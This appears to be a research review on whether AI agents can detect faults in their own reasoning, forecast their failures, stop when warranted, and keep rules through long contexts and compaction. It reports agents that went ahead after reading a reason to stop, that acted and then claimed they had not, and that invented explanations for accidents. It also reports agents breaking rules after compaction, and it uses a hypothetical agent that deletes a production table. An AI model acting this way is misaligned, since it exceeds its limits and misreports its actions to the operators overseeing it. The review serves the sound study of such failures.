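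The rise in surprisal does not prove that the models detected interference, because any strange word makes the text after it harder to predict, and the altered answers soon diverged from the unaltered ones they were compared with. Cetoli acknowledges that generating a few unaltered tokens from the same point would have given a more thorough comparison. The low rate of explanations may understate what the models can do, because the software kept replacing "the" while they tried to comment. When one model tried to correct a typo, it wrote that the typo was "in hammock", because the software had replaced "the" with "hammock" there too.

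### Changes to the model's internal state

A model may notice a strange word in its answer by reading it, as any reader would. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can also report on what happens inside them. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, used a method called concept injection, which changed the activations of several Claude models without changing the text. To represent a concept such as dust, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when a prompt asked about the word "dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the result to the model's activations while asking whether the model detected an injected thought.

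A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported noticing a thought and named the right concept. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, so that it could not infer the answer from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

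Some failures would mislead anyone who relied on the model's report. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting a thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey did not ask explicitly about injected thoughts, but asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, object that an injection may simply make a model more likely to say yes. Llama 3.1 8B appeared to detect up to 97.3% of strong injections in the first layer, but these injections shifted it just as strongly towards "yes" when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two effects were nearly identical across all settings, so the results gave no evidence that the model had detected anything.

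The objection is weaker against Lindsey's result. Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found that injection did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often. The model also had to name the injected concept, though the injection could have helped by making the word more likely. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may have an ability that Llama 3.1 8B lacks.

To keep a tendency to say yes from affecting the result, they then injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama which one. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but only when they injected the concept in an early layer. So the small model had some information about where its activations had changed, even though its yes-or-no answers were useless as reports.

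Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that behaviour alone cannot establish introspection, because a model may succeed by using surface clues. For an operator, whether the maintenance agent truly introspects matters less than whether it reports real faults and avoids false alarms. With a 20% success rate under the best conditions, Opus 4.1 would be unreliable for this purpose.

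### Why a change inside the model may go unreported

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, 2026) measured how much information a model contains about a change to its activations and how much of that information reaches its answer. They altered OLMo 3 32B's activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model to identify that sentence. They also trained a probe to identify it from the activations at the point where the model would answer.

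Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance, or 11.1%. By the time its developers released the base model, before they trained it to act as an assistant, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. The information was therefore available long before the model could report it. The model's accuracy also depended on which layer the researchers altered, and was only 37.7% when they altered a slightly later layer of the released model.

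The probe had an advantage because it was trained on 288 labelled examples, while the model had none. Rubin and colleagues also found that a probe could locate the altered sentence 37.2% of the time in an untrained network with random weights. A probe may therefore be detecting a simple trace of the alteration, and its success does not show that the model uses that information. Other researchers build monitors that read such signals without asking the model.

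The signals may also reach the model's predictions and its explicit reports by different routes. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared how models continue their own text and text from other sources. After training as assistants, models were more certain on their own text, with entropy three to four times lower. Each of the five models compared had its lowest entropy on its own responses. The effect grew with model size and was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters.

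Part of the explanation is that the models keep an internal measure of how unexpected the latest token was, and become less certain when it is high. When asked, they can also report that someone inserted text into their response, but this uses a different mechanism that operates only just before they answer. This fits the results from Sleight of Word, in which every model became less certain after a substitution, but hardly any described it. Models may need to be asked before they report a change.

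### Tests on frontier models in 2026

Napa and colleagues could not test closed frontier models, because the companies that run them do not let outsiders write into the models' hidden reasoning. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, worked around this by editing visible text. Some services let a user write the beginning of the model's reply, known as a prefill. The researchers found harmless questions on which a model always gave the same preference, such as indie games over blockbusters. They then inserted text, presented as the model's own, that argued for the other option, and asked the model whether it had written that text.

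Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of these edits as foreign, depending on where the researchers placed them, and never identified unaltered text as foreign. It had to answer without reasoning first. With the most helpful prompt they tried, it recognised 95% of edits to a mock reasoning block in the visible reply. The ability can therefore be much stronger than the answer to a plain question suggests. No similar test has yet shown whether the ability extends to hidden reasoning.

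Recognising the edit did not always change what the model did. When Wang and colleagues wrote the opening of Opus 4.5's answer, the model said in 28% of trials that the text was not its own but still argued for the inserted preference. When they inserted a complete earlier reply, the model returned to its own preference without recognising the edit in 28% of trials, and recognised the edit but went along with it in only 4%. An agent could likewise recognise a line in its notes as foreign and still delete the database the line names, or ignore the line and never warn the operator.

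The researchers also tested models on longer records of agents at work, including attempts to fix software. Results varied greatly with the kind of record and with details that had nothing to do with authorship. The evaluation software had added hidden formatting tags to some GPT-5.2 messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a reason to think it had not written the text. Removing the tags substantially changed how often models claimed to have written the messages. *Prefill awareness*, by Africa, Souly and colleagues, likewise describes the ability as inconsistent and shallow, and reports that it rarely appears in ordinary conversation unless someone asks.

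### Invented causes and explanations after an accident

When a model remarks on a planted fault, it often misstates the cause. In the rowboat trial, Qwen2.5-72B claimed that it had meant to write "That's all!", but the software replaces only the word "the", so the model had begun to write something else. Gemma 3 27B claimed to have put "scarf" in its answer to be playful. Qwen2.5-14B found "doormat" in its reply and blamed the user for a typo in the question. All of these explanations sound more ordinary than the truth, and the models' text contained no information about the software that changed their words.

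Lindsey produced the same effect in Claude Opus 4.1 by changing its activations. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey forced it to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. Lindsey repeated the test but injected the concept of bread into the activations before the reply. Opus 4.1 then claimed more often that it had chosen the word, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect.

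The model's answer about whether it had meant the word therefore depended partly on a real internal state from before the reply. But it invented the reason it gave, and readers can't reliably tell from the wording which part reflects that state and which part is invented. In one case the invented reason was plausible enough for the model to state it confidently.

Suppose the maintenance agent has deleted a production table and the operator asks why. The agent may reply that it misread the name of the database, and this may be true. But if compaction left the ban on touching production out of the summary, the agent cannot see that the ban is missing, and may still blame a misread name. The operator might then rename the databases and leave the faulty summary in place. If the agent blames an ambiguous instruction, the operator may rewrite a prompt that was already clear.

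An investigator should treat an explanation of this kind as a lead to check. If the agent claims it read in a file that the table was on staging, the investigator can use the log to see whether it read the file before issuing the delete command and what the file contained. Rerunning the task with the production ban restored can test whether losing the ban caused the deletion. The investigator should also save the context from before the deletion, because after another round of compaction the agent may be answering from only a summary of what it did.

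A model's claim about whether it did the work at all needs the same caution. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim software fixes as their own when the fixes had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied authorship of almost everything, including most of its own successful work. An agent that denies having run a command may be wrong, but the harness's log records which commands it issued.

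### From planted faults to natural ones

An agent's natural mistakes are probably harder for it to detect than most planted faults. The model assigns a low probability to a substituted "canoe", so its next predictions shift. But when the maintenance agent wrongly notes that a database is on staging, it usually does so because it assigned that note a high probability. The internal measure of surprise that Asvin G. and Lindsey describe would then give little sign of the error. They also found that a model's entropy tends to fall as it continues its own text with little randomness, so an agent could become more certain as it builds on a false note.

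When reasoning degrades naturally, an agent also gets some clues that these experiments leave out. A delete command may return an error, or a table that should hold only old test data may contain records from today. An agent can react to such results without any insight into its own workings, because they come from outside the model. In the search runs studied by Xia and colleagues, models wrote doubts in their reasoning as their searches went badly. Doubting an answer is different from recognising the faulty step, though, and whether agents can predict their own success is a separate question.

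The models may also have had too little reason to comment on the planted edits. Most of the exam questions remained solvable after an edit, and a model that can still reach the answer may ignore a stray sentence. An agent might take more care before an irreversible deletion, but none of these studies planted a false belief in an agent's notes to test whether the agent would notice it before causing real damage.

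The best agents now in use might do better than the low scores in these studies suggest. Cetoli used only models that fit on a single 48 GB graphics processor, often in compressed form, which may have changed their behaviour. The newest model Lindsey tested was Opus 4.1. Napa and colleagues suspect that closed frontier models would detect edits to their reasoning more accurately than the open models they tested, and Opus 4.5's results with visible text lend this some support.

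The evidence is least encouraging for faults that remove text. In Napa and colleagues' study, models mostly failed to detect that half their reasoning was gone. Even when told a step had been deleted, they could almost never identify where. Kimi K2.5 found one gap because the letter H was missing from a list of options, but a summary that omits the production ban may leave no gap in the remaining text.

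## Whether agents know when they are failing and stop

An agent that cannot find the faulty line in its own notes may still be able to tell that the job is likely to fail, and stopping or calling a person at that point could be enough to prevent harm. In tests so far, though, agents' estimates of their own success have mostly been far too high, and agents often carry on even after reading information that gives them reason to stop.

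### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 software tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. For each attempt, another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Using the same model for both jobs meant that the estimates differed only in what the estimating agent could see and how the researchers phrased the request:

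- Before the work, it read the task and the existing code.
- During the work, it read the run so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it read the finished patch (the proposed change to the code) and could explore the changed files.

The estimating agent never ran the tests used to decide whether a patch worked. Kaddour and colleagues also repeated the final review with an instruction to look for bugs.

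| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. An operator who accepted every patch with an estimate of 70% or higher would have accepted most of the failed ones.

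Reading the finished patch did not help the agents tell good attempts from bad ones. The AUROC fell from 0.62 before the work to 0.58 after it for GPT, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude, and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini, though these drops are too small to be statistically significant with 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what made the task hard. In one case, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewing agent gave 82% after reading a tidy patch that turned out to fail.

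Confidence fell during successful and failing runs alike. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and GPT's from 67% to 47%. The averages for successful and failing runs stayed within 5 percentage points of each other throughout. An operator who stopped every run in which confidence dropped sharply would therefore have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones. Claude's estimates fell slightly further in successful runs (46 points, against 38 in failing runs), so treating a larger drop as a sign of failure would have misled the operator.

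Gemini is a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, though the 0.64 is imprecise because only 22 runs succeeded. Its average estimate was still 80% at that point.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend in some models when they asked the working agent for its own estimate. They ran ten model configurations on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software problems, and asked for an estimate after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, and so more overconfident. Their AUROC rose in the early steps because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, but later fell below its starting value as their confidence slowly rose on the tasks they failed too.

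Every OpenAI model in the same experiment except GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning effort got somewhat better at telling success from failure as it went along. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before each step did no better than those that did not, and sometimes did worse. An operator therefore cannot assume in general that falling confidence means trouble or that rising confidence means progress, and would have to base any such rule on past runs of the same model on similar work.

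### Looking for bugs: a uniform shift or a better signal

Instructing the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested. The reviewer might have lowered every estimate by a similar amount, which reduces overconfidence but leaves the ranking of patches unchanged, as in the earlier example of five cleanup jobs. Or it might have found real faults and lowered its estimates more for the patches that contained them. Only the second change helps an operator choose which patches to inspect.

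To separate the two, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for patches that worked and for patches that failed.

| Model | Fall for working patches | Fall for failed patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

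The bug-finding instruction shifted GPT's estimates almost uniformly. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success, corrected them better. It reduced the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate among predictions of similar confidence) from 0.42 to 0.01, while the instruction reduced it only to 0.30. Gemini and Claude appear to have gained real information from the instruction, but the difference between working and failed patches was not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 for Gemini and p = 0.09 for Claude).

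In one task, a reviewer looking for bugs gave a better signal than the ordinary reviewer that a patch would fail. The patch added a missing identifier to a list of fields that a library catalogue fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working because the line matched its neighbours. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% because it followed the data further and saw that a later function would drop the field.

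The more sceptical review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary one. The reviewer still rated 45% of the failed patches at least 70% likely to succeed, down from 72% under the ordinary review. If the same held for the maintenance agent, its reviewer would often approve a bad deletion even after actively searching for problems.

Agreement between models offered little extra protection against wrong forecasts. Before the work began, all three models made the same forecast of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but that forecast was right on only 13% of those. When instructed to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Three confident models can all be wrong for the same reason, so an operator should not treat their agreement as three independent judgements.

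### Whether the estimate or the decision is at fault

An agent might continue a failing task because it misjudges its chances, or because it ignores its own judgement. Barkan and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes. They first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most could rank the tasks by how likely they were to succeed better than chance.

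More capable Claude models were less overconfident and appeared to be better at ranking tasks by their chance of success, while the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. But most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models. Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning for this test so that a model could not solve the task before predicting whether it would succeed.

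They then offered each model a series of nine contracts, over 512 trials. The model stated its chance of solving a task and accepted or declined. It earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one, so with a chance p of success its expected profit was

p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1

Accepting a contract was therefore profitable on average only if p was above 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, which made the expected profit zero whether a model accepted every contract or declined every contract. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the context so that the model could learn from them.

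By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of those offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned roughly nothing. GPT-4.5 and the other Sonnet models also improved, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. The models' ability to rank tasks barely changed, so the gains came mainly from declining more often. A model benefits from its ranking only if it declines some tasks, and declining the half it rates lowest can be profitable even when the ranking is mediocre.

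Given their estimates, the models' decisions were roughly rational. Each model had a threshold above which it accepted almost every contract and below which it declined almost every one. The threshold could depend on how much money w the model had made so far. At the threshold, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 - p) × u(w - 1) = u(w)

where u(w) is the value it places on having w dollars. Barkan and colleagues solved this equation for each model and found that all of them valued more money over less and were averse to risk. The models lost money because they overestimated their chances.

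The models had to state an estimate and then a decision on the same line, so they may have chosen the decision to fit the number they had just written. An agent at work usually writes no number before it issues a command. The experiment shows that a model can act consistently on an estimate when asked for one, but it didn't test whether an agent will form one unprompted. In a job like the maintenance agent's, the right threshold would also depend on how much harm a wrong deletion does compared with an unnecessary stop.

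### An explicit option to quit

Agents may also carry on because they haven't been told they can stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on the 144 scenarios of ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, door locks and medical records. The user means no harm but leaves out something important. The study compared three prompts: a standard one, one that added that the agent could quit at any time, and one that told it when it must quit. The third prompt required the agent to quit if it could not rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely, but not if it could take a safe action or find the missing information safely.

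In one scenario, the user asks the agent to withdraw all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the standard prompt, the agent assumed the first address was correct and sent the money there. With permission to quit, it said the note was ambiguous but sent the money anyway. With explicit rules for quitting, it stopped and asked which address to use.

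Averaged over all models, the explicit rules raised safety scores by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Permission alone raised safety by only 0.17. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Safety, standard prompt | Safety, explicit rules | Change in helpfulness | Share of tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 | 2.23 | -0.01 | 72% |
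| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 1.87 | -0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 | 2.13 | -0.06 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 1.15 | +0.06 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.43 | +0.03 | 1% |

The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The open-weight models mostly ignored the rules, except for Qwen3 8B, which quit 35% of the tasks.

The drop in helpfulness was small partly because of the scoring. An agent that quit a risky, ambiguous task and asked for clarification scored 3 out of 3 for safety and 2 out of 3 for helpfulness, while models with the standard prompt averaged about 1 for helpfulness. Every scenario also contained a hidden risk, so the study could not measure how often the same rules would make an agent abandon a routine job. The rules are easy to add, but operators should first test them on ordinary work and count the needless stops.

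### Carrying on after reading the reason to stop

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 newer models for both acting when they shouldn't and stopping unnecessarily. It used 263 pairs of tasks that differed in one detail. The agent should go ahead in one version and refuse or ask in the other, for example because information is missing, a tool has failed or two records contradict each other. A model passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

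Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 59.5% of pairs, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models went ahead correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done, but stopped correctly on only 59.1% of the tasks they should not have done. Opus 4.7 was the only model better at stopping than at acting. Models found it easiest to stop when they lacked a suitable tool and hardest when the evidence conflicted. The maintenance agent would face conflicting evidence if a log showed a database on staging while the server listing showed it on production.

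The models refused or asked about as often in stopping tasks that involved a change (63%) as in those that only required a report (62%).

In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already seen the reason in a tool result and went ahead anyway. This complicates Barkan and colleagues' conclusion that poor estimates are the main problem, because these agents had the evidence and did not act on it. The two results may be compatible, since the contract experiment required a judgement before each decision, while *AgentAbstain* let the agent decide whether to pause and make one. A harness could ask for such a judgement before every irreversible command, although the answer would probably be overconfident.

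In 2.6% of the runs that called for stopping, the agent acted and then claimed it had not. GPT-5.1 did this in about 10% of the stopping tasks that involved a change, and GPT-5.2 in about 9%. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. An operator who relies on the agent's closing message would miss some of these actions.

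These tests, like the quitting study, use obstacles researchers placed in the task. They show whether an agent stops when it can see a reason to stop, but an agent that lost the production ban when its context was compacted sees no such reason.

### Whether a self-check shares the fault

The main argument against having an agent review each step as a safeguard before carrying it out is that the review relies on the same material as the step. If the maintenance agent's notes wrongly place a database on staging, the agent will reread them and conclude that the deletion follows. If a summary has dropped the production ban, the agent can't check the step against it. Even when the text is correct, the model may confuse two similar database names when planning the step and again when reviewing it.

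Agents miss some of their own errors because of what is already in their context, and a fresh context could help them catch these errors. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues for reviewing work in a separate session that cannot see the conversation that produced it. It cites research by Tsui on 14 open-weight models without a reasoning mode. On average, these models failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output, although they could correct the same errors when the text appeared to come from someone else.

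However, the measured benefit of a fresh session has been small. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reanalysed data from that earlier study, also by Song, which used 30 pieces of code and documentation written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Opus's F1 score, which combines the share of errors a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are correct, was 27.1% when it reviewed the work in the original session and 28.6% in a fresh one. This difference could easily be chance. The fresh reviewer also didn't see the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once.

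A fresh context cannot remove faults that come from the model's training. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested for such faults by having six models judge wrong answers to medical image questions, in fresh contexts and without being told which model had written each one. All six were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, depending on the model. If a model accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.3 means it accepts about 37% of its own, and a ratio of 8.5 means about 68%. The task is very different from an agent's work, but it isolates this effect well.

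In Kaddour and colleagues' comparison on 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini rated GPT's patches more likely to succeed. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's 91% and its own 72%. These results do not show that models generally favour their own work, and GPT's patches did succeed more often in the main experiment. Unlike the medical study, this comparison mixed good and bad work, so it could not show whether a model is especially likely to miss its own mistakes.

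Using a different model as a second reviewer appears to help. In Song's data, one fresh review by Opus plus one by another company's model found 56.7% of the planted errors, against 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Opus. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer than Opus. The lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Opus reviewing its own work. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them, and many of the other Opus records lack the raw output needed to check them.

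Agents can also misjudge other agents' work. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read other agents' data analyses and estimated how often repeating each analysis with slightly different choices would lead to a more positive conclusion. Its estimates correlated only moderately with the actual outcomes (0.34) when the data contained a real effect, and weakly (0.18) when it did not. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70 out of 100, whatever the analysis.

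The reply to the shared-fault argument therefore only partly succeeds. Telling Claude and Gemini to look for bugs gave a somewhat better signal, and a different model can find errors the first one misses. A fresh session helps with lost rules only if the harness gives the reviewer the operator's original instructions, because a reviewer that receives the agent's summary won't see the rules it left out. Evidence from outside the model may help more. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that running code made agents less overconfident, while searching the web made them more so. Code returns a definite result, whereas noisy search results can still look like support. The maintenance agent would learn more by querying the server's name than by rereading its own notes.

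### Training agents to forecast failure

Prompts leave the model's weights unchanged, so researchers have also tried to train better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had the small model Qwen2.5-7B state its chance of eventual success after choosing each action. Training rewarded a stated confidence c according to the final outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

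reward = 1 - (c - Y)²

If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is 1 - p(1 - p) - (c - p)², which is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, so exaggerating confidence lowers the expected reward. An agent with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.84 if it reports 20% confidence, but only 0.48 if it reports 80%.

Hathidara tried four versions of this reward on ALFWorld's household tasks. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that it usually failed, since its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A model that gave the same low number every time could have achieved a similar calibration error. But the agent's confidence also became better at separating successful runs from failed ones. In the first three steps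 of a run, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, between 56% and 66% belonged to successful runs, up from 49%.

The agent had learned which tasks it would fail, but not how to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its AUROC for distinguishing attempts at the same task was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after. This ability matters most for catching degraded reasoning. An agent that knows large cleanups are risky can ask for supervision at the start, but it cannot use that knowledge to detect that a faulty summary has spoiled this particular cleanup at step 200.

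Results were more encouraging in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. The trained agent got better at telling apart attempts at the same task, with AUROC rising by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three. But the gain disappeared over the whole run, and most of the faults that build up in a long job come after those early steps. Hathidara used one training run for each version of the reward, and nobody has yet shown the same effect in a frontier model.

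*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains each agent to write an assessment of its own answer and the next agent in the chain to use that assessment. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predict an agent's success from its internal activations rather than its own statement. This worked better than methods based on the agent's output in three small open-weight models.

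## How agents lose the rules they were given

An agent that stops whenever it sees a reason to can still lose a rule in two ways. The rule can stay in the context but lose influence over what the model writes as the conversation grows, or compaction can delete it. In either case, the maintenance agent might drop a production table, and its command log would look the same. The remedies differ. Repeating a rule that is still in the context may strengthen its influence, but a deleted rule has no effect until the harness restores it.

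### Rules that stay in context but lose influence

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured how well 12 models kept to written rules as a conversation got longer. In each of 4,416 trials, a model helped to debug a simulated web application. On the second turn it read a policy file with eight rules, all about the format of its responses. Three required it to open with a status label, close with an audit tag and include an incident number. The other five prohibited bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". A script could check every rule by matching text, so the results did not depend on another model's judgement.

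After 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and Gamage scored that response. Mistral Large 3 showed the clearest decline, over 30 trials at each depth:

| Turn | Included the incident number | Avoided bullet points | Avoided code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 53% | 93% |
| 13 | 100% | 37% | 73% |
| 16 | 100% | 33% | 77% |
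| 20 | 100% | 27% | 80% |
| 25 | 100% | 20% | 53% |

At turn 13, every report included the incident number, but 63% contained bullet points, which were prohibited. Someone monitoring the agent only by checking for incident numbers would have found no violations. The decline was uneven, and Mistral followed the other three prohibitions in at least 87% of trials at every depth.

Gamage ran the conversation in three versions, or arms, which differed only in the tool definitions that the harness sent to the model:

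- The plain arm, which produced the figures above, had just the three tools the task needed.
- The cloud-tools arm added definitions of 20 cloud-management tools, about 10,000 tokens in all.
- The padding arm added 20 definitions of similar length for neutral monitoring functions.

Padding caused only 38% as many extra failures as the cloud tools in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no extra failures in Llama 3.3 70B. If length alone did the harm, padding should have caused as many as the tools did, so the content of the added text seems to matter more than its amount. Similarly, in tests by Hong and colleagues, sentences resembling the answer lowered accuracy. The padding result fits poorly with Gamage's explanation that accumulating text draws the model's attention away from the policy file, and with a regression in which the number of tokens predicted failures but the number of turns did not. Only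 Gemini and Llama were tested with padding, so the cause of Mistral's decline remains unclear.

Another possible explanation is that the model copies its own earlier responses. Each response that includes the incident number gives the model an example to follow on the next turn. Avoiding bullet points leaves no such example, and any response that uses them becomes an example of breaking the rule. This would be a form of the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in their counting task. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Separating them would require replacing the model's earlier responses with ones that obey every rule, then measuring compliance at the same depth.

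To turn the decline into a limit that operators can use, Gamage defines Safe Turn Depth (STD) as the turn at which compliance with a prohibition falls to 50%. If c(t) is the share of trials that comply at turn t, t₁ is the last tested turn above 50% and t₂ is the next tested turn, then

STD = t₁ + (t₂ - t₁) × (c(t₁) - 0.5) / (c(t₁) - c(t₂))

Mistral avoided bullet points in 53.3% of trials at turn 10 and 36.7% at turn 13. Linear interpolation to 50% gives a Safe Turn Depth of about 10.6 turns for that rule (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 16.7).

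A model at its Safe Turn Depth still breaks the rule half the time, and Mistral already broke the tested rule in 27% of trials at turn 5. A ban on deleting production data needs a much stricter threshold. Safe Turn Depth also depends on the agent's tools. Qwen 3.5 fell to 50% compliance at 7.1 turns in the plain arm, but complied in only 10% of trials at turn 5 in the cloud-tools arm. Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions before the model reaches its Safe Turn Depth, but did not test whether repetition restores compliance.

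The contrast between prohibitions and requirements fits Mistral better than the other models. Only four of the 12 models have results for each rule separately. Of these, Gemma 4 31B was almost unaffected, with two violations in 363 trials. Qwen 3.5 always included the incident number and went from avoiding bullet points 60% of the time to 10%, but it left out the required audit tag more than half the time at every depth. In Nemotron 120B, part of the gap between prohibitions and requirements opened because the model got better at following the requirements. In the plain arm, it included the incident number in 37% of trials at turn 5 and 100% at turn 25.

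Formatting rules may also be easier to break than rules about actions. Models tend to write lists, and the final request for a detailed report encourages this, whereas dropping a production database takes a specific command. Gamage proposes testing bans on revealing credentials and similar rules next, so the 73% and 33% are not estimates of how often agents would break such a ban.

### Rules that compaction deletes

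Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether models follow rules about actions. Each session began with a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. Harmless work then filled the context, and at the end the user asked for something the rule forbade, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The model responded with a single tool call, and software checked whether it broke the rule. Chen ran nine such tasks three times on each of seven models, with the rule in view, after compaction, and with no rule.

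| Model | No rule given | Rule in view | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

DeepSeek broke the rules in 16 of 27 episodes after compaction, compared with 10 of 27 when it had never received them. Chen suggests that the summary made the pending request look routine, but the difference could be chance.

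Violations depended on whether the summary kept the rule. Three other models judged, by majority vote, whether each of 81 compacted contexts still contained it. One judge marked every rule as missing, so a rule counted as kept only if both of the others found it. The agent broke the rule in none of the 18 episodes where it was kept and in 40% of the 63 where it was missing.

Chen also checked whether context length could explain the result. GLM-5.1 never broke a visible rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary from which Chen had removed the rule, and stopped when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

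In a further test, one model wrote the summary and another chose the action. The figures are violation rates over 15 runs each, all on organisational rules:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

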